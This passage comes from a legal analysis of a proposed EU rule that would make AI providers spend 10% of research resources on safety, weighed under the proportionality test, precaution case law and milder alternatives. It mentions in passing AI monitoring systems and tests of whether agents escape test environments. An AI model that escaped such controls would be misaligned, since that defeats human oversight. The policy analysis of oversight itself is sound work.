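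Another problem of definition is whether monitoring counts towards the share. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute it covers. Suppose P's agents use 4.5 billion euros of computing a year, half of its research total, and P monitors them at the same rate. The monitoring would cost 900 million euros, and counting it would take P past 10% without any additional research. Monitoring may well reduce risk sooner than research does, but it is a way of meeting Article 55, and a law meant to produce new methods should not count it.

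A 10% floor on staff hours or salaries would most clearly fail the proportionality test. P already meets that floor, even though it gives safety only 2% of its computing. A measure contributes nothing to its aim if most of the regulated companies could meet it by doing what they do now, or less.

### How far precaution eases the burden of proof

Nobody can say how likely an AI catastrophe is, but under the precautionary principle the EU may act against a serious risk before scientists are certain of it. The leading case on how this affects proportionality is the European Court of Justice's *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2010). Afton made MMT, a metallic petrol additive that an EU directive had limited to 6 milligrams of manganese per litre from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014. According to a summary by the London barristers Brick Court Chambers, the company complained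 that Parliament and the Council had departed from the Commission's impact assessment, which found no evidence to justify banning any particular metallic additive, and that they had not assessed the risks scientifically.

The Court upheld the limits. The legislature first had to identify the possible harm and assess the risk comprehensively, using the most reliable data and the latest research. It could then restrict the product even if the results were inconclusive, provided that real harm was likely if the risk materialised. Solicitors Journal's *Social skills* says the evidence may be "frankly, debatable". According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the Court held that protecting health and the environment outweighed Afton's economic interests.

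In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), a case about antibiotics in animal feed, the EU's lower court held that a precautionary measure cannot rest on a purely hypothetical risk. The incidents of summer 2026 help the EU meet that standard, although inferring a risk of catastrophe from them is still an extrapolation. It is also unsettled whether the precautionary principle applies to AI at all. The Treaty mentions it only for environmental policy, but the courts have extended it to human health, and systemic risk includes harm to health.

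Even if the precautionary principle applies, it would support only part of the EU's case. In *Afton*, the only real uncertainty was about the danger of MMT, because less MMT in petrol means less of it in the air. With a safety share, it is also uncertain whether the remedy would work. The principle can excuse the lack of proof that advanced models will cause a catastrophe, but Parliament and the Council would still need evidence that research reduces the risk, and a reason for choosing 10% over 6%.

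The Court also noted in *Afton* that the limits could change once the Commission had developed a test for the additive's effects. This suggests that the precautionary principle would support a permanent safety share with no review less than a temporary one.

### Five milder measures

A milder measure makes the 10% share disproportionate only if it would work equally well, but the legislature should still show that it considered the alternatives. In *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010), the Court partly struck down rules on publishing the names of people who received farm aid, because the EU institutions had apparently not considered less intrusive versions, such as publishing only larger or longer-running payments.

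One alternative is to require results, such as P's agents not escaping from test environments. P could choose the cheapest way to comply, and no public money or effort would go into research for its own sake. Where a good test exists, this is better than a share. But many of the worst risks have no such test, and Anthropic's experience shows how quickly existing tests can become inadequate as models improve. Requiring results is also not always milder than requiring a share, since a very hard problem could cost P more than 700 million euros a year.

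The law could instead require resources in proportion to the risk, which would in effect make Measure 8.2 of the Code binding. A provider with a harmless model would then pay little. But risk is hard to convert into money. ptd assumes, as an admitted simplification, that danger doubles with every 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Danger would then grow almost 150-fold between 169 points, the score of GPT-6 Astra, and 205 points, yet the share ptd proposes at 205 is 25%. Without an accepted conversion, the AI Office would have to argue about the amount with each provider, and its evaluation unit has only 36 people. The EU could reasonably say that a fixed share would take effect sooner and be easier to enforce.

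Disclosure is the least burdensome option. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish figures about every two weeks, with an outside auditor and real liability for false statements. Publicity might shame some companies into spending more, but a company at 12% might spend less if it learned that its competitors were at 6%.

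P's best argument on necessity is that the EU has never tried compulsory disclosure and so cannot know that it is insufficient. The EU could answer that waiting for several years of data is risky while models improve this fast. Under lenient review that answer would probably be enough, though it would be more convincing if the law required disclosure first and the 10% floor a year later.

A levy for independent research would remove the incentive to relabel, and the findings could be public. But outside researchers would need access to P's models, and P would lose both the money and the results, so a levy of 700 million euros would burden it more than a share of the same size. A smaller levy would be milder but would fund less research. A levy would also look like a tax, which Article 114 TFEU cannot support. A modest fee for outside evaluators would be easier to defend because it resembles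 the supervisory fee for large platforms. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers hire independent evaluators and that governments and industry make sure these evaluators have funding and access.

The last alternative is a floor that falls when a provider proves that its risk is low. Suppose the normal floor is 10% and a provider with an approved safety argument owes 5%. P would have to redirect 200 million euros instead of 700 million. EU pesticide law places a similar burden of proof on manufacturers, who must show that an active substance is safe before the EU approves it. Safety arguments of this kind also have some precedent in AI. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little catastrophic risk from automating research, and expected the company to revise its public report as a result. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators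 access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

This alternative is the strongest challenge to a flat 10%, because it never burdens P more than the flat share would, apart from the cost of an optional review, and it rewards P for making its models safer. Its weakness is that the proof of safety may be unreliable. A mistaken approval would take 500 million euros a year away from safety research at a company whose models are dangerous. The EU could limit that risk by having the AI Office appoint the reviewers and by making each approval expire when the provider trains a more capable model.

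| Alternative | Burden on P | As effective as a 10% share? |
|---|---|---|
| Required results | Could be far below or above 700 million euros | Better where reliable tests exist, otherwise no |
| Resources matched to risk | Depends on the AI Office's assessment | Possibly, with many more experts |
| Disclosure | Accounting and audit costs | Unproven |
| Levy for independent research | The whole levy, with no results to keep | Only if the levy is large and researchers have access |
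| Floor that falls with proof of low risk | 200 to 700 million euros, plus the review | Probably, if reviewers are independent |

The Court may not examine the alternatives this closely. Solicitors Journal's *Defining possession in the European Court of Justice* observes that in property cases the Court is quick to conclude that a milder measure would be less effective, so the balance of interests decides the case. P's complaint concerns business freedom rather than property, but it is just as economic, so the Court would probably treat it the same way.

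### Weighing 10% against one-third

A one-third share would take about 3.03 billion euros from P's other research, equal to 31% of that research spending and 15% of P's turnover. For a 10% share, the figures are 7% and 3.5%. These burdens have to be weighed against the benefit to the public.

One way to compare them is by how much each would have to reduce risk to justify its cost. ptd puts the damage from the worst nuclear disaster at 700 billion dollars. If an AI catastrophe would cost 700 billion euros, spending 700 million a year is worthwhile if it lowers the annual probability by 0.1 percentage points. A one-third share would have to lower it by 0.43 points. These figures overstate the cost because they treat every redirected euro as lost to P, even though P would keep the results of the research.

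By the same calculation, the case depends heavily on catastrophic harm. The most damaging AI attack so far, according to ptd, was a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that cost 3 to 6 billion dollars. If the share prevented only attacks of that size, it would have to lower their annual probability by 12 to 23 percentage points to justify 700 million euros. The law's recitals should therefore explain why much larger harm is plausible rather than rely on past incidents.

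Competition makes the difference between the two percentages larger. A developer that sells nothing in the EU would not have to comply, so P could avoid the obligation by leaving the European market, where it earns 5 billion euros a year. Redirecting 700 million euros costs P 14 cents per euro of European sales, so it has a reason to stay if its profit margin on those sales is above 14%. At a one-third share, the cost rises to 61 cents, and almost any company would leave. Europeans would then lose the model, and P would do no additional safety research. A share that high could therefore defeat the purpose of the obligation, and P could raise this under suitability as well as balance.

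If P stayed, a 10% share would slow it down only a little. If the delay in Gan's baseline applied to P, taking the 700 million from capability research would postpone the end point of development by about two weeks, and taking 3.03 billion would postpone it by two months or more. Rivals could gain somewhat more than this suggests. As Epoch AI explains, companies at the frontier spend heavily on experiments to find out what works, and those behind them can learn from the results and skip much of that expense. But final training runs are a small part of research compute, so P could comply by cutting experiments and still train its next model.

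Gan's results also bear on where safety compute should come from. Once capability research uses more than 64% of all compute, taking safety compute from it reduces services to customers less than taking it from the compute that serves them. One leading developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. This supports a floor on research resources over a floor on all compute, because the former mostly displaces other research, while a company could meet the latter by serving its customers less.

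The legislature would have considerable freedom to strike this balance, as the CJEU accepted in *Sky Österreich*. Preventing mass harm is at least as important as the public access to information at stake in that case. The EU would probably win a challenge to a 10% share, but to defend a one-third share it would need much better evidence of the benefit than anyone has produced.

### Small providers, phase-in and expiry

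A flat percentage is hardest on small providers because accounting costs do not shrink with the research budget. Suppose separating safety research from other research costs any provider 2 million euros a year. For P, that adds 0.3% to the 700 million it must redirect. A provider with a research budget of 200 million euros and a safety share of 3% would have to redirect 14 million, so the same 2 million would add 14%.

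Exempting every provider below a certain budget would create a cliff. With a threshold of 500 million euros, a company at 499 million would owe nothing, and one at 501 million would owe about 50 million. It would be better to apply the 10% only to spending above 500 million. P would then owe 950 million euros of safety research instead of 1 billion, and a company just over the threshold would owe almost nothing.

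An exemption would weaken safety, since a small company can build a dangerous model. It could also look like favouritism. Mistral, the leading European developer, came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, and American providers would point this out if the threshold exempted the company. The EU could defend the exemption better if small providers still had to disclose their shares, and Article 55 would apply to them in any case.

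Phasing in the share reduces the burden but conflicts with the obligation's aim. If the floor rose from 4% to 10% in steps of two points a year, P would redirect 1.6 billion euros over four years instead of 2.8 billion. But in Gan's model, safety research is most valuable early, because knowledge gained early reduces the risk for longer. P would not need new staff to reach 10%, so a single year at 5% should give it enough time to plan its experiments.

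An expiry date would sacrifice less safety and do more to help defend the law in court. In *Vodafone*, the Court considered that the roaming rules were temporary, and *Afton* suggests that precautionary limits should be revised as the science develops. If the law expired after five years unless Parliament and the Council renewed it, they would have several years of disclosed figures to judge whether a 10% share had produced anything useful. With a review in the fourth year, providers could decide in time whether to start longer projects.

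### The versions most and least likely to survive

The table compares two versions of Article 55a. Both would apply to providers of models with systemic risk.

| Step of the test | Most likely to survive | Most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability: unit | All research spending, with a fixed method for pricing a provider's own chips | Staff hours |
| Suitability: qualifying research | New safety methods; no routine monitoring or mixed work; random audits | "Safety research", as each provider defines it |
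| Necessity: alternatives | A year of disclosure first; a written comparison with milder measures | No comparison |
| Necessity: link to risk | Floor falls to 5% for a provider that proves low risk to independent reviewers | Same floor whatever the risk |
| Balance: amount | 10% of spending above 500 million euros a year | One-third of everything |
| Balance: scope | Research on models offered in the EU | All research worldwide |
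| Balance: time | 5% in the first year; expiry after five years | Full share at once, with no end date |

P spends 8 billion euros a year on research on models offered in the EU, including 240 million on safety. Under the stronger version, P would redirect another 135 million euros to safety in the first year of the floor and 510 million a year after that. If P proved that its risk was low, the amount would stay at 135 million a year. Under the weaker version, P would need 427 more safety researchers but would not have to give them any chips.
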